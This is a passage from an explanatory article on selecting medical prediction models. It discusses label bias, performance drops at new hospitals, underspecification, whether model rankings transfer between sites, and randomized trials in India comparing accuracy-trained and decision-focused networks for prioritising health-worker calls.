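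| | Model that predicts cost perfectly | Model that predicts illness perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost patients found | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Seriously ill patients found | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The first model has perfect sensitivity, specificity and AUC on the cost labels, so any reasonable criterion would select it, but it misses every seriously ill patient with poor access to care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a label, because it is reliable and easy to measure.

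The remedy is a better label. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that predicting a more direct measure of medical need improved both accuracy and equity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they later developed a much fairer and more accurate algorithm, but notes that their findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

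Checking a label may not require many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. But this is possible only if someone has recorded the alternative labels.

Missing labels can cause similar problems. In the Ugandan tuberculosis programme, people with very low X-ray scores gave no sputum, so a developer who used those records to choose a new model could not credit it for finding cases the old one missed.

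### When the model moves to another hospital

Models often do worse on patients from a new hospital, as the winner of the PhysioNet sepsis competition did. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, report a similar drop for networks that classify images from a swallowed capsule camera. They trained one network, Swin-B, on images from a Norwegian hospital and tested it on other images from that hospital and on images from Delhi. Its macro-F1 was 0.312 on the Norwegian images and 0.190 on the Delhi images, while changing the random seed typically moved the score by about 0.01. The Delhi images differed in camera and patients, and possibly in how doctors labelled them, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

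Some of these drops may reflect a different mix of patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) tested models on hospitals left out of development, and in four cases found a gap between internal and external performance. Prediction errors were larger for patients who differed more from the development patients. A model with poor average performance at a new hospital may therefore still work well for patients there who resemble the development patients. If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, Bayes' rule can correct the predicted risks.

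Other failures come from clues that exist only in the development data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer in the dataset. A clinic using the network to help diagnose a lesion would not have marked it yet. A more accurate metric makes this worse, because the best model on the original data uses the ink.

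D'Amour and colleagues were mainly concerned with a different problem, which they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose that at one hospital, every patient with pneumonia has both a shadow on the lung and an X-ray from the portable machine, and no healthy patient has either. One network learns to recognise the shadow, and another learns to recognise the machine. If the two networks agree on every validation patient's score, then log loss, AUC, net benefit and every other metric computed from scores and labels will be the same for both. But only the first network will work at a hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone.

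D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in every application they studied, including medical imaging and predictions from health records. Changing something as arbitrary as the random seed could change how a model behaved under more demanding tests without changing its ordinary test results.

They recommend testing directly for the behaviour that the application requires. Developers can compare results across subgroups, use data from another source, or alter an input in a way that should not change the answer. Inflammatix did something similar when it rejected candidates whose results differed between two laboratory instruments. Such tests can distinguish candidates that perform equally well on validation data, but only by differences that the developers thought to test.

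### Does the ranking of models carry over?

A drop in performance would matter less for model selection if all the candidates dropped equally, because their ranking would not change. Hanson and Jha tested whether the ranking held by training 11 kinds of network on the Norwegian images and ranking them by macro-F1 on the Norwegian, Delhi and German datasets. The Norwegian ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the German ranking but only 0.19 with the Delhi ranking. Swin-B came first in Norway and Germany but fifth in Delhi. The network that came first in Delhi was seventh in Norway and ninth in Germany.

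They also trained 11 configurations of two networks on a mixed dataset and compared the Delhi and German rankings. The correlation for macro-F1 was −0.21. Repeating the calculation from their published scores gives about 0.65 for AUC and −0.64 for the Matthews correlation. All three figures are imprecise because there were so few configurations. But in the PhysioNet results, too, AUC rankings carried over to a new hospital better than utility rankings. Metrics that measure how well a model ranks cases may carry over better than metrics that depend on its classification threshold. That would favour selecting models by a ranking metric and then resetting the threshold at each site, as the Google team did in Zambia.

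A changed ranking may matter little if the leading candidates perform similarly. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports six hyperparameter searches for networks that outline lesions, all guided by the Dice coefficient on validation images. In five, the chosen setting was not the best on at least one outside dataset. According to the paper, this does not establish that selecting on validation data measurably reduced performance.

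Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, measured the loss on a much larger scale. They studied methods that train on labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from the source where the model will be used. Their 11 transfers between sources covered brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. They trained over 80,000 checkpoints and tested 13 selection criteria that need no labels from the new source.

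None of the criteria was reliable. One, the error on labelled data from the original source, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy at the new source in one brain-scan transfer and 0.07 in one chest X-ray transfer. Even with the best criterion for each transfer, which a developer could not have known in advance, the selected checkpoint was on average 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the best available.

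Part of this gap is luck, because the comparison is again with whichever checkpoint did best on the evaluation images. Luck should matter most for the brain scans, which had only about 100 images in each validation set. The average gap was 7.3 points for the brain scans and 5.6 points for the X-rays and retinal images, so luck probably does not explain most of it.

Labelling a few images from the new source improved checkpoint selection. Xiong and colleagues labelled 25 scans in the brain-scan transfer and 5% of the validation images in the other transfers, then kept the checkpoint that was most accurate on them. Average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 78.2% for the best label-free criterion and 84.5% for the best checkpoint. With only five brain scans, or 1% of the images in the other transfers, accuracy was 74.8%, lower than with the best label-free criterion. The comparison used the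 average of sensitivity and specificity, so the results may differ for a clinic that needs a particular minimum of either.

Unfamiliar data is not automatically better for selecting models. In general machine learning, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared ordinary validation accuracy with accuracy on a combination of features held out from training. Ordinary accuracy was usually the better guide to performance on other new combinations, although the models it selected still scored an average of 9.26 points below the best possible choice. Validation patients from a second hospital are likewise most useful if they resemble the patients at the hospital that will use the model.

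### High risk and high benefit are different

Even accurate predictions at the right hospital do not determine whom to treat. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, in *Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities*, describe two common ways to allocate scarce help, by a person's risk or by the expected effect of helping them. For a person with characteristics *x*, that effect is

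$$\text{benefit}(x)=P(\text{good outcome}\mid x,\text{treated})-P(\text{good outcome}\mid x,\text{untreated})$$

Suppose a health worker can phone only one of two women who may stop listening to a health-information service. The first has a 90% chance of stopping without a call and 88% with one. The second has a 50% chance without a call and 20% with one. A perfect risk model ranks the first woman higher, but calling the second reduces the chance of stopping by 15 times as much (30 percentage points instead of 2).

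Developers cannot compute how much treatment benefits an individual patient from an ordinary validation set, because each patient was either treated or not. They can estimate the benefit for groups of patients if treatment was randomized, or if they are willing to assume that treated and untreated patients were otherwise comparable. Net benefit does not measure this, because it counts every true positive equally, however much treatment helps.

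The result also depends on what the doctor would have done without the model. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80 of 100 cases. Model E finds 90, including all 80 of the doctor's. Model F finds 85, including all 20 that the doctor misses. If both models raise the same false alarms and the doctor acts on every alarm, the doctor finds 90 cases with E and 100 with F, although E has the higher sensitivity. If the doctor ignores the alarms, neither model helps. To choose between them, developers need validation data that include the doctor's own decisions and, ideally, how the doctor responds to the model.

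### A field trial of two training losses

A programme in India provides rare evidence on what happens when a model is trained for decisions instead of accuracy. The non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, most of them very poor. Many stop listening, so health workers phone some of them to encourage them to continue, but there are far too few workers to call everyone.

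Verma, Mate and colleagues, in *Case Study*, randomly compared two ways of choosing whom to call. Both used the same type of neural network to predict four probabilities for each woman, namely her chances of listening next week with and without a call, depending on whether she was listening now. A formula turned these into a priority score called the Whittle index, and health workers called the women with the highest scores. Both methods therefore aimed at the benefit of a call, and they differed in the training loss:

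- The accuracy-trained network minimised the log loss of its predicted probabilities.
- The decision-focused network maximised an estimate, from past records, of how many women would keep listening if health workers followed its call list. This required a differentiable version of the priority score.

Decision-focused learning had done better in earlier simulations. In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), the network trained for accuracy had the lowest predictive loss, but the decision-focused network consistently led to better decisions, including on ARMMAN's data.

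The trial split 9,000 women into three groups of 3,000. One group received no calls. In each of the others, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks, and the team followed all three groups for another four weeks. A woman counted as engaged in a week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The main outcome was the drop in the number of engaged women since the start, summed over the weeks. It was 1,765 in the group without calls.

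| | Trained for accuracy | Trained for decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Drops prevented, compared with no calls | 181 (10%) | 560 (31%) |
| *p*-value, compared with no calls | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Log loss, all women | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Log loss, women with the highest true priority | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Share of top-ranked women who truly had top priority | 22% | 41% |

The "true" priorities come from how the women behaved during the trial. The decision-focused network predicted much worse overall but slightly better for the women who mattered most for the call list. A developer choosing between the two finished networks by overall log loss would have picked the one that prevented fewer drops.

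But the trial does not establish that decision-focused training was better. Verma and colleagues compared each method with no calls and reported no direct test between the two on the main outcome. Their coefficients and *p*-values imply a *p*-value of roughly 0.14 for the difference, so chance could explain it. They found significantly larger gains in listening after calls chosen by the decision-focused network (17 seconds per message, against 7). But this measure compares the same women before and after a call, and the two networks chose different kinds of women. A network that tended to pick women during a fortnight when they listened unusually little would look better on this measure even if the calls had no effect.

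An earlier trial also makes the 10% figure look uncertain. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that among 23,003 women, an accuracy-trained model reduced drops by 32% compared with no calls, which is as large as the later effect of decision-focused training.

Boehmer and colleagues re-analysed the 9,000-woman trial because nobody had shown that its original statistical methods were valid. Whether a woman gets a call depends on the scores of the other women in her group, which breaks the usual assumption of independence. They compared the women selected for a call with the women the same network would have selected in the group without calls.

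The re-analysis could not establish an average benefit over ten weeks for the accuracy-trained network, and the result for the decision-focused network was borderline. The decision-focused network had a clear benefit for women called in the early weeks, who had the highest priority. The accuracy-trained network also had a clear benefit for these women after adjustment for their characteristics. The re-analysis strengthens the case that well-chosen calls work, but it remains uncertain whether one training loss is better than the other.

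### From listening to health

Listening is only a proxy for health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested, in a larger trial of 34,453 women, whether calls chosen by the decision-focused model changed what mothers knew and did. In the first two of three enrolment groups, 30.6% of surveyed women in the call group were still taking calcium after delivery, compared with 24.4% of similar women who received no call (*p* = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (*p* = 0.098).

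This is modest evidence. Of 22 survey comparisons, two had a *p*-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one. One of the two was a question about the baby's birth weight, and the scoring counted only answers of 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more as correct. Since 99% of women in both groups said they knew the weight, the difference may have little to do with knowledge. The third enrolment group, where women already listened more, showed no significant effect.

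The survey results may also be biased in favour of the calls. The model chose 4,495 women, but only 3,469 answered the phone, and Dasgupta and colleagues surveyed only those who answered. The comparison group was not filtered this way, so it included women who would not have answered a call and may have been less interested in health advice. The team matched women by priority score, which may not fully correct for this difference. Fewer than half of the eligible women in each group responded to the survey.

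The trial had no accuracy-trained group. It therefore provides no evidence on whether decision-focused training improves health more than ordinary training does.

### Why there are so few trials

No published trial appears to have selected one model by validation loss and another by a clinical figure of merit from the same set of candidates, then compared patient outcomes. The Indian trial with 9,000 women is the closest example, but it compared two training losses, and its outcome was listening to messages. Verma, Mate and colleagues believed it was the first real-world study of decision-focused learning, and the 2026 summary of the programme still describes the field evidence as limited.

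One reason is the number of patients required. Suppose the two selected models lead to the same decision for 90% of patients. For the other 10%, following the better model reduces the share with a bad outcome from 10% to 8%. Across all patients, the share falls from 10% to 9.8%. A trial that assigned every patient to one model or the other would need about 700,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

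A more efficient trial would run both models on everyone and randomise only the patients for whom they disagree. It would need about 6,400 such patients, which means screening 64,000. That is still a large trial, but a national screening programme could run it. The developers would already have both models among their saved checkpoints.
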